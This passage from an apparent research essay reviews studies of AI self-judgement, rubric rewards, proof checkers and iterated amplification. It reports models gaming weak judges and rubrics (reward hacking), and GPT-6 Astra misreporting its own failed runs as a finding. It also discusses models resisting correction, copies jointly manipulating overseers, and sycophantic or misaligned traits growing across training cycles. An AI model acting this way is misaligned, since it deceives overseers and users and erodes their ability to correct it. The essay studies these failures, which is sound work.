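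According to the R-Zero paper, 79% of the labels were correct in the first round and 63% in the third. When Chu and colleagues ran R-Zero for longer, the model's scores peaked in the second round and then declined.

Labels can become less accurate even as the model gets better, because the Challenger keeps writing harder problems, and the Solver still trains on the wrong labels. *AERO* (2026), which describes a similar loop, reports that the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell to 35% by the fifth round, so almost two thirds of the labels would have trained the model on a wrong answer. AERO's own method of checking answers also became less accurate, but it remained considerably more accurate than the vote throughout.

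The decline isn't inevitable. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes training a model on a small amount of labelled data and the model's own labels. Over three rounds, the model's labels became more accurate even as the problems became harder. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a model learned without labels to answer questions about satellite images, and its accuracy rose from 63.2% after one round to 71.3% after six. Its progress had nearly stopped by then, but it continued to improve when the researchers kept adding new data, so a plateau may sometimes come from a shortage of questions rather than a limit of self-judgement.

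Better filters can remove some of the bad questions. Sick and colleagues kept a self-written question only if the model reached the same answer twice more, once in a fresh context and once after rewording the question. They then dropped any question that the student already answered the same way every time, since training on it would teach the student little. These tests are good at catching vague questions but much worse at catching mistaken beliefs. If a model gives the same wrong answer seven times out of eight, the question will usually pass both tests, and training will push the model towards giving that answer every time.

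### A judge that learns too

The J-Zero experiments by Chu and colleagues are the most encouraging recent evidence for self-judgement on open-ended tasks, and they borrow directly from IDA. A Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them and a Judge scores the answers. After each round the Judge trains on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it:

- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, since only the Solver has trained to answer such tasks.
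- An answer built from subtasks should beat one written in a single call. The Challenger splits the task, the Solver answers the parts and the Challenger combines them.

The second kind of pair uses Christiano's amplification step, except that the result trains the Judge instead of the model that writes the answers. Neither label uses the Judge's own scores, which avoids the most obvious circularity.

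The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B, each at the best point in its training. The open-ended tasks include creative writing, planning and personal advice.

| Version | Tasks with known answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a Judge that never changes | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero without the subtask pairs | 53.2 | 18.7 |
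| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds. With a fixed Judge, the scores rose just as fast for three rounds and then levelled off, presumably because the Solver had learned all the distinctions the Judge could make.

Most of the improvement came without any training of the Judge. The version with a fixed Judge accounts for 7.8 of the 9.5 points gained on tasks with known answers and 6.8 of the 11.2 gained on open-ended tasks. The Judge also began as a reward model that other researchers had trained on human and AI preferences, so the loop included a good deal of outside judgement before the first round.

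Chu and colleagues also asked an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answer in each pair was better. In the first round, it chose the answer built from subtasks only 21% of the time, so roughly four out of five labels favoring that answer were wrong. The figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%. Meanwhile, Opus's agreement with the Solver-over-Challenger labels fell from 88% to about 66%.

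This is a warning about the early rounds of IDA. Splitting a task made the answers worse until the model became good enough at the parts, so distilling the early answers would have made the model worse. Nothing inside the loop revealed this, and the researchers found out by checking with another model.

### Biases of model judges

The marks a language model gives depend on more than the quality of the answers. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, every model gave 10 out of 10 more often than any other mark, which leaves little room to tell a good answer from an excellent one. When a model compared two answers, it chose the first 56% of the time on average, a fairly mild bias. Song and colleagues also warn that a change in the length of a model's answers can be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

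Models also prefer text written by models. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, had models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between products, and between academic papers, using descriptions written by people or by language models. The models tended to choose the items described by a language model. A hiring study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written to those written by people, with a bias of 68% to 88% even when the content was equally good.

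The cause is less clear. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) discusses several explanations. A model's own answers may be better, but the preference remains after researchers allow for quality. The model may also prefer familiar text, or it may treat a certain style as good, and so both write in that style and reward it. Greater ability doesn't seem to fix this. In a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), more advanced models were no fairer to others' work and were sometimes less fair.

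How much a model's preference for its own work matters depends on what it is comparing. If all the candidates come from that model, a uniform preference raises every mark equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. A preference for a style does more damage, because it favours the candidates most typical of the model and leaves the next round with less variety. The bias is worst when a better answer comes from another source. For example, a model comparing its own transit plan with an experienced planner's may reject the better plan, which it should learn from.

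### Marking real work by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests models on tasks that its own staff do, such as designing charts and planning research projects. People, not models, grade the results against the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A model would have to score 100% before Epoch handed the task over to it.

Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Asking it to review its report would have helped only if it could notice the mistake it had missed the first time.

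A month later, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

A model that leads the benchmarks may therefore still fall short of a good employee on open-ended work. Epoch graded the models' work, not how well they judged it, but GPT-6 Astra misread its own failed runs, which shows that a model can do a task badly and also misjudge the result.

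Another Epoch project suggests that the problem extends to AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, the self-distillation method, without having seen it. The best attempts achieved 15% of its gains.

### Better or only more certain?

Self-judgement works best on errors that a model makes some of the time and can recognise when it looks again. A model drafting a transit plan may add up the construction costs wrongly in one draft out of three, or forget to compare the new line with a similar one. A second call to the model can catch the mistake, and training on the corrected drafts should make it rarer. A judge can also pick out a right answer that only a few attempts reached, which a majority vote would miss. On two sets of mathematics problems, Sunkaraneni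 and colleagues found that comparing answers in pairs recovered 85% and 77% of the gain that a perfect judge would have made, far more than a majority vote did. They also found that a judge that tends to prefer wrong answers lowers performance.

Choosing among a model's own drafts can't correct an error that appears in every draft and that the model also judges to be correct. For example, if every draft underestimates the cost of tunnels and the judge has learned the same figures, no choice of draft will fix the estimate. When most drafts share an error, or the judge favors it, training makes the model more consistent but not more accurate.

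As with repeated voting, a model's own judgments don't show whether training is helping. Shafayat and colleagues could tell by using the answers to about 174 problems, which they used only to decide when to stop training. A transit plan has no answer key, so the equivalent would be a small set of plans that experts had judged carefully.

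## Can experts, rubrics or checkable tasks anchor the judgements?

A developer can use a few carefully judged plans to decide when to stop training, but supplying the rewards takes far more judgements than a city's transit planners could make. A cheap model could give most of the rewards if it learned to judge as the experts do. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests how well this works.

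### A weak judge with an expert behind it

Ye and Benton trained models on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the best first experiment to run on a proposed alignment research project. Stronger models played the part of the human expert, with Claude Opus 4.1 reviewing the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 reviewing the plans. They wrote a detailed critique of each piece and then scored it from 0 to 100. The judge that supplied the rewards was weaker, because Ye and Benton built it from the same model they were training.

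To measure how much improvement was possible, they first trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This took up to roughly 100,000 judgements and raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. They called this improvement the performance gap and compared methods that used fewer expert judgements by the share of the gap each recovered.

Training on the weak judge alone helped at first, but within a few hundred steps the model over-optimized and the expert's scores for its work began to fall. At its peak, the model recovered 8% of the gap for stories, about 3 points, and 39% for plans, about 7 points. Finding that peak still required the expert, whose scores Ye and Benton checked every 50 to 100 steps.

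Ye and Benton then tried two ways of passing the expert's judgement on to the weak judge. First, they gave the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria with instructions for scoring them. A strong model wrote the rubrics after comparing the expert's critiques with the judge's. They kept the rubrics that brought the judge closest to the expert, trained the model until the expert's scores fell, and then had new rubrics written using its latest answers. Second, they fine-tuned the judge on the expert's critiques, with fresh critiques every few hundred steps.

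| What the judge received | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the expert | 8% | 39% |
| Revised rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retraining on a small number of critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Retraining on a large number of critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

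For experiment plans, the weak judge did no better with the rubrics than without them. For stories, the rubrics helped, but nearly all of the gain came before the second revision. Ye and Benton think that once a model has trained against a judge, changing the judge's instructions does little to correct it.

### Why critiques worked better than scores

Ye and Benton also trained a judge on the expert's scores alone, with as many examples as the largest retraining run on critiques. The model over-optimized against this judge within 200 steps in every round.

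A score gives a judge little information about what is wrong with an answer. Suppose an expert gives a transit plan 55 out of 100 because its passenger forecast ignores a competing bus line. A judge that learns only from the score might conclude that short plans or plans with few maps get low scores. A model trained against that judge will soon exploit the mistake by writing longer plans with more maps. If the expert also writes a critique explaining the fault in the forecast, the judge can learn to look for that fault in other plans.

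The judge trained on critiques also wrote its own critique before giving a score, while the other judge gave a score directly, so some of the difference in their results may come from the extra reasoning. But in another test, a judge trained on the critiques without the expert's scores did just as well as one trained on both, so the critiques seem to contain nearly everything the judge needed.

The judge also has to keep seeing new answers. Ye and Benton used the judge from each successive round to train a fresh model. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on the original model's answers. But training with the judges from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, while training with the first-round judge, which had seen only the original model's answers, did not.

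A little mathematics shows why early agreement can mislead. For a small training step, the change in the expert's average score is roughly

ΔJ ≈ η × E[R × A]

where η is the size of the step, R is the expert's score for an answer, and A is how far the judge rates that answer above the model's other answers to the same prompt. If the judge tends to prefer what the expert prefers, the average is positive and training should help. But the formula describes only the answers that the model gives now. Training makes the answers that the judge overrates more common, and agreement falls. Ye and Benton found that estimates of this kind usually predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were dropping. Sudden failures, such as incoherent or very long answers, may explain part of the error.

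### What a human expert would change

The "expert" here was Opus, a language model, so recovering 100% of the gap means getting scores from Opus as high as those of a model trained directly on Opus's scores. It doesn't show that people would enjoy the stories or that the experiments would teach researchers anything. Any bias in Opus's scoring would count as quality throughout.

Opus may also be easier to learn from than a person. It writes long critiques without getting tired, and for the plans it came from the same company as the judge, which could make its reasoning easier for the judge to imitate. But its scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points. Ye and Benton studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice.

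Even with these large savings, experts would still have a lot of work to do. The smaller retraining runs began with 3,000 critiques and used 1,500 more in each later round. If an expert spent an hour on each experiment plan, the first 3,000 critiques would take nearly a year and a half of full-time work. If a planner needed a week to assess each transit plan properly, the same number would take almost 60 years. Experts could judge smaller pieces instead, as people did with the book summaries, but they would then miss faults that appear only in the whole plan.

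### Turning a list of criteria into a reward

Rubrics ask less of experts, who can write down what a good answer needs and leave the marking to a model. For each criterion k, the marker decides whether the answer meets it (gₖ = 1) or not (gₖ = 0). If wₖ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

For a transit plan, the criteria might be a construction cost estimate with weight 3, a discussion of flooding with weight 2, and a comparison with a similar line with weight 1. A plan that has the first and third but doesn't discuss flooding scores 4/6, or 0.67. Rubrics can also list faults, and an answer earns those points by avoiding them.

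A rubric-based score is much easier to inspect than a single score for overall quality, but it is still a proxy reward. A model can exploit it by getting credit for criteria it hasn't met or by meeting criteria that don't make the answer better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured both kinds of exploitation.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in some runs, and GPT-OSS-120B in others. The researchers compared both graders with a panel of stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

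With the weak marker, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and worked out what share all three panel members rejected:

| Marker | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
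| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end, the panel saw no progress in most of what the weak marker rewarded as progress. Results were similar on a separate test, HealthBench, which is a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak marker peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong marker was still improving when training ended, at 0.316.

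In about a third of the wrongly credited answers, the criterion asked for several things and the answer had only some of them, like a transit plan that gives the construction cost but not the maintenance cost. In another third, the marker gave credit for something the answer had only implied. The rest were merely on the right topic or mentioned a related idea. The strong marker made about a seventh as many mistakes, but it still made all of these kinds, in almost the same proportions.

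### A good marker with a bad list

Better marking does not fix faults in the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong marker with those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubrics, but the same judges preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without them.

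The panel also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing what a medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether a better balance of criteria would have prevented the decline.

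Rubrics written by people still put too much weight on what an answer includes. This made up 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. A transit rubric written by planners would probably have the same weakness. It could require a section on flooding, but a model could meet that requirement with a long, useless one.

### Changing the rubric during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the marker, then had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark its answers to questions from outside the training set. On medical questions, both scores rose at first. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Earlier experiments found the same pattern with reward models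 trained on preferences, so breaking quality into explicit criteria doesn't prevent over-optimization.

Their remedy was to remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. If "well organized" counts every time, the model can learn to start every answer with a tidy list, but this earns reward less reliably if the criterion is often removed. Within a step, all answers to the same question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

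Removing half of the criteria raised the average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones, but the best scores during training hardly changed. On scientific questions, the model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all the criteria were kept. The method mainly slows the decline, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain much less from it.

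Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to locate the peak in the panel's scores without using a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write the same text with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods move closer together as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak marker, they stopped converging within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

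This is a useful exception to the rule that a model's own outputs don't show when to stop, but it only detects poor marking. With the strong marker, the likelihoods kept converging to the end of training, even though the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the original model. The method measures how well the model has learned the rubric, not whether the rubric is good.

Other researchers change the criteria themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing faults in a rubric before training, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys methods that train the rubric writer alongside the model. According to the survey, even these adaptive rewards still depend on human records and standards, which determine what the judge learns to reward.

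### Checking proofs until a fault appears

We have a better chance of finding out whether a judge is right in mathematics. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but not one written in ordinary English. An English proof is still either valid or not, and an expert can usually tell which, so it is a useful case between a Go game and a transit plan.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write such proofs and to check them. Mathematicians first scored a set of proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatally flawed. The checker then learned to predict the scores, with a reward of

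1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the expert's score and s′ is the checker's.

A checker could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a low score for a fault that didn't exist. To prevent this, experts also scored the checker's analyses, and a second model learned from those scores to judge whether a reported fault was real and serious enough to justify the score. With this second model as part of the reward, the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the second model itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The checker's scores remained as accurate as before.

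As the proofs got harder, scoring them by hand became slow. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with extra checking:

1. The checker analyses the same proof many times.
2. When an analysis reports a fault, several further calls review it, and the majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score survive review, the proof receives that score. If no reported fault survives, it receives a 1. Unclear cases go to a human expert or out of the data.
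4. The checker trains on these labels.

This is very close to IDA, with the judge as the model being improved. The first three steps are amplification and the fourth is distillation. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels entirely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels matched expert judgement well, but give no rate of agreement.

The method relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find. Suppose a single analysis has a 20% chance of noticing a gap in a proof. Then 16 independent analyses have a 97% chance of finding it, and reviewers only need to check the place where an analysis reports the gap. But if the checker has no chance of noticing the gap, even a thousand analyses will label the proof as perfect, and the next checker will train on that label. Obfuscated arguments are also a problem for this method.

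The proof writer's reward also encouraged it to report its own mistakes. Shao and colleagues had found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in a single response tended to call the proof correct even when the checker easily found flaws. They therefore gave 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for an accurate assessment of it. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets the full reward of 1. A worthless proof gets nothing if the model calls it perfect, but can still get 0.24 if the model describes the faults accurately.

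The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the checker's grades. The results also required a lot of extra computation during the test. For each hard problem, the model started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

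### From checkable answers to research reports

A developer could hope that training a judge on mathematics will also make it better at judging transit plans. The judge might learn to look for unsupported steps, redo calculations and discount a confident tone, which are useful for both tasks.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used this idea to train its Kimi K2 model, as Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kimi K2*. For tasks with no checkable answer, K2 writes several responses, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs using rubrics. Kimi's announcement of the model gives writing a research report as a typical example of such a task. Moonshot first trains the critic on preference data. Then, while K2 learns from mathematics, code and other tasks with verifiable rewards, Moonshot also uses K2's attempts at those tasks to update the critic. The critic is therefore continually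 trained on the current model's work, in cases where a reliable check can show which answer was right.

This addresses the problem that Ye and Benton found with a judge that had seen only old answers, but it doesn't follow that the critic's new skill carries over to research reports. Bai and colleagues say that the skill does carry over, and that the whole process improved creative writing and other open-ended abilities. K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall in a public comparison based on more than 3,000 blind user votes, but that ranking reflects everything that went into K2, including its size, data and preference training. To measure the transfer, one would have to train two critics that differed only in their practice on checkable tasks and compare both with experts on open-ended work.

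K2's rubrics were also biased toward clear, single answers and penalized disclaimers such as "this may not be accurate". Bai and colleagues acknowledge that K2's answers may therefore overstate certainty when a question is ambiguous. This would be a serious fault in a transit plan, because the uncertainty of a passenger forecast may matter as much as the forecast.

### How far does judgement transfer?

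The most relevant older experiments come from OpenAI, where researchers trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. Jan Leike, who had worked on the experiments, described the results in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The strong models clearly outperformed the weaker ones on a range of language tasks, but only barely when judging which of two responses was better. The experiments tested learning from weak labels rather than transfer from mathematics to other subjects, and the models are now old. The results still suggest that good judgement may be harder to draw out of a model than other abilities.

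Leike also described a way to create answers for the judge to practise on. Someone takes a response of unknown quality and deliberately adds a flaw, which almost certainly makes it worse. For example, they could double a passenger forecast in a transit plan or remove a river crossing from the budget, and then train a judge to prefer the original.

Realistic flaws are hard to create. In the OpenAI experiments, a critic model trained on code with bugs that people had inserted became much better at finding such bugs. But when people used its critiques to judge code with mistakes that a model had made naturally, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. A judge of transit plans could likewise become good at spotting doubled forecasts and still miss the errors that planners actually make.

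Another approach is to turn more of the work into checkable tasks. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters explore a set of software tools and write its own tasks. Each task came with a program to check the result, an example solution and three examples of failure. The researchers kept a task only if the program accepted the solution and rejected the failures. Training on 800 such tasks raised the model's average success rate on existing tests from 12.0% to 23.5%. The rate rose from 16.2% to 44.9% on web browsing but only from 2.5% to 4.2% on airline bookings.

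Those tests used the same tools as the training tasks, so they showed transfer only to similar tasks. A program can check parts of a transit plan, such as whether the budget adds up or whether the timetable needs more trains than the plan funds, but it can't determine whether a faster line is worth two years of closed streets.

### Graders in late 2026

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is fairly optimistic about transfer. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview from August 2026, he calls AI research "pretty verifiable". A model can practise by training many small models, and the results are easy to measure. A researcher trying to double training speed can also tell when they are halfway there, whereas a mathematician often can't tell how close they are to a proof.

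He thinks the least verifiable part is deciding which large experiments to run, because even a leading company gets only a few tries. This is also the part most like choosing a transit system. He expects skills from small experiments to carry over to these decisions well enough, calling the likely transfer "pretty good, but not amazing".

Greenblatt's main evidence that training on checkable tasks transfers to others is that models have improved a lot since GPT-4 even at tasks that are very hard to verify, such as writing essays. This is a fair argument against expecting no transfer at all. But those models also had more computation, better data and direct human feedback on such tasks, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from practice on checkable ones. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, doubted that a model could go from verifiable tasks to running Google or persuading a president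 without experience of that kind of work. Greenblatt thinks a model can learn to pick up a new field quickly, as a capable generalist does. They agreed that the size of the transfer is an empirical question.

Christiano seems to see better graders as a temporary help. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) introduces an interview with him from 16 November 2026 and summarises his views. Christiano thinks that fixing exploitable rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He also thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, which is a much higher standard than grading research reports well.

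The same summary describes the hope that AI systems will work out the solution themselves as they improve. Someone would then have to judge whether their solution was right, and alignment research has no answer key. Leike argued in 2024 that evaluating such research should be easier than doing it. Judging the experiment plans in Ye and Benton's study was a small version of this task, and another model made the final judgement about which plans were good.

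## Do the model's values survive repeated rounds?

Better graders improve the answers a model learns from, but a model that writes excellent transit plans could still develop goals that its overseer doesn't share. IDA trains each new model on the work of the previous one, so a flaw in one model's values could pass to every later model and might grow over time. The argument that this won't happen uses induction, the method mathematicians use to prove that something is true of every whole number.

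### The argument by induction

The argument starts with an aligned person and repeats two steps. Amplification must turn an aligned A[n] into an aligned team, and distillation must pass that alignment on to A[n+1]. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to supervise a model far smarter than themselves. The team that trains A[n+1] should be at least as capable as A[n+1], since A[n+1] learns to copy the team's answers.

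In practice, neither amplification nor distillation is certain to preserve alignment. If each round has a 95% chance of preserving it, and failures can't be repaired, the chance that all ten of ten rounds succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Alignment also comes in degrees. Imagine that a single number, eₙ, could measure how far the model's values are from the overseer's after n rounds. Each round multiplies the existing error by r and adds a new error, d:

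eₙ₊₁ = r × eₙ + d

If the error starts at zero and d is 1, ten rounds bring it to 26 when r is 1.2, to 10 when r is 1, and to 4.5 when r is 0.8. With r at 0.8, the error never exceeds d/(1 − r), which is 5. Much of the disagreement about IDA's safety is about whether r is above or below one.

### Aligned parts and the whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, argued in *Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal* (2018) that the scheme needs a nearly perfect imitation of a person. Training makes a model match the person on the training examples, but a model capable of matching human thought could differ from the person in ways that the examples don't reveal. A small difference may do no harm when one copy answers one question, but it could matter a great deal when thousands of copies work together and give each other questions that no person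 has ever faced.

He also doubted that a system built from aligned parts would itself be aligned. Suppose H asks one copy of X which council members oppose a transit plan, asks another what each of them worries about, and asks a third to write each member a letter about those worries. Each copy can answer its ordinary request in good faith. Together, the answers may amount to a campaign of manipulation that no copy intended and that H, who sees only the results, doesn't notice. In the extreme case, a large enough team of people following simple instructions can carry out any computation, including a harmful one, just as a set of transistors can.

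Wei Dai, another longtime critic of the scheme, raised a problem with the human overseers in *Can Corrigibility Be Learned Safely?* (2018). A capable AI could manipulate a person who reads a long document it wrote. One protection is to let each overseer see only a small piece of text at a time. But people recognise a strange or manipulative request partly from context and experience, and a few words on a screen give them little chance to use either. The overseers would then have to rely on written instructions or a model trained on data to understand what users want, and either could be wrong.

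Christiano answered that the imitation can be imperfect as long as it is corrigible, meaning that the model wants to help its overseer find and fix its mistakes. An assistant that misunderstands how much privacy its client wants, but cares about getting this right, will ask the client and improve. When such a model helps train its successor, it will try to make the successor more faithful to the client than it is. Christiano had already suggested in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that longer thinking might even make a well-meaning policy more aligned. In the notation above, he expected r to be below one.

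This answer works well for errors about privacy or bus fares, but less well for errors in the model's willingness to be corrected. A model that is slightly too reluctant to accept correction may make its successor even more reluctant, which would put r above one for the error that matters most. Yudkowsky thought that any system that pursues goals tends to resist correction, because changing its goals usually makes its present ones less likely to be achieved. Neither side could test its view in 2018, since no model could yet do the work of a human overseer.

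### Safe copying and its price

Even if amplification preserves alignment, distillation could lose it. Imitation is probably the safest way to distil, because each new model then approximates a larger team of people, and no step in the chain involves searching for a way to get a high score.

A model that trains on rewards does search for high scores, and may find them by misleading the overseer. Rewarding each step instead of the final result doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that H rates every situation s with a number V(s), and that a step from one situation to the next earns the difference between the two ratings. Over T steps, the rewards add up to

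[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + [V(s_T) − V(s_{T−1})] = V(s_T) − V(s₀)

All the intermediate ratings cancel, so a model that maximizes the whole sum optimizes for a final situation that H rates highly, by any route. IDA was meant to avoid this broad kind of reinforcement learning.

A model trained to imitate another can match it on every training question and still differ elsewhere. In the comments under Christiano's essay on AlphaGo Zero, one participant called safe distillation the hardest part of the scheme and asked what research there was on it. The participants discussed three techniques. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it on them. In verification, they try to prove that the model stays within certain limits on a whole range of inputs. Transparency means trying to understand the model's internal workings.

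The commenter Ofer accepted that these techniques could help make a model safe but doubted that the result could keep up with its rivals. Developers who put no safety restrictions on a model's design can search every possible design, while those who need to trust the result can search only some. Ofer expected that replacing the safe distillation step in IDA with the best unrestricted one would produce a more capable agent.

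In 2019, Ofer put numbers on this. Suppose that OpenAI, with a fixed budget of $10 million a year, would need X years to build an agent with general human-level abilities. Ofer estimated how long it would take to build an aligned one with IDA, assuming that distillation used only supervised learning and whatever made it safe:

| Time needed for the aligned agent | Probability that this would be enough |
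|---|---|
| 1.1X | 3% |
| 2X | 5% |
| 5X | 10% |
| 10X | 30% |
| 100X | 60% |

Ofer still thought amplification might be the most promising approach to building powerful, aligned systems, but that it would probably need help from governments to hold back the competition. The replies were more hopeful. In 2017, Christiano had given a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train state-of-the-art agents that were also benign. Another participant gave about a 50% chance that things would go well without any coordination. Ofer argued mainly from a general expectation that restricted methods lose to unrestricted ones, and knew of no strong evidence either way.

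One commenter pointed out that early research might not settle the question in time. If an approach to safe distillation makes little progress, the problem may be too hard, but the approach may also be wrong, or researchers may have started too early. Optimists could therefore stay optimistic until it was too late to prepare an alternative.

Imitation now looks more competitive in one respect than Ofer expected, because language models get much of their ability by learning to predict text that people wrote. But leading developers also use a great deal of reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's recipe for V4, the specialists train on rewards first, and the student then imitates them. A chain of imitation that includes such a model no longer traces back only to people, so part of the safety argument no longer applies.

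### Do traits grow when a model trains on itself?

We can now observe some of what happens to a model's character over repeated rounds. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models a trait and then trained a series of models, each on text written by the previous one. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) The seven traits included sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, a superstitious belief in luck, "bliss" (a gushing, mystical tone), and misalignment, which showed up in answers such as advice to put an entire work bonus into a single tech startup.

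In the simplest version, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of the trait. The model then answered questions about personal dilemmas, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers. That copy answered more questions for the next cycle. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. A trait counted as having grown if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's score.

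| Training method | Starting point for each cycle | What happened to the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | The original model | Mostly persisted or faded |
| Fine-tuning on free-form documents | The original model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Preference training | The original model | Mostly persisted or faded |
| Preference training | The previous cycle's model | Often grew, sometimes to an extreme |

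Whether a trait grew under fine-tuning also depended on small changes in the amount of training data. The belief in luck grew when the first model trained on 24 examples and each later one on 30 or 40. When the first model trained on 26, the belief fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Misalignment grew in a 32-billion-parameter model that trained on 30 documents per cycle, but not when it trained on 50. With much more data, traits were stable, and bliss lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing.

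When traits did grow under fine-tuning, the models usually became less coherent. The model with the strongest belief in luck eventually answered almost entirely in lucky emojis. Roe and colleagues see this loss of coherence as a natural barrier to extreme traits. It would also make the problem easy to notice, though a subtler fault in a model's values might not make its writing incoherent.

The preference training used direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The preferred response came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. The reference was the model from the previous cycle, so the penalty never limited the total distance from the original. Because this rewards a model for becoming less like the original, it isn't surprising that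 its traits grew. The setup is meant to imitate a company that keeps updating a model for users who like its newest habits, which is a realistic worry after the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

For IDA, these results favour starting each distillation from the original model, so that only the training data carries a trait forward. They are weaker evidence for the induction itself, because the experiments had no amplification step and the researchers gave the models their traits deliberately. A trait that persists for 20 cycles corresponds to an r of about one, so a fault in the first model would persist rather than shrink. If bad traits can fade when a model trains on its predecessor's output, good ones such as honesty may fade too.

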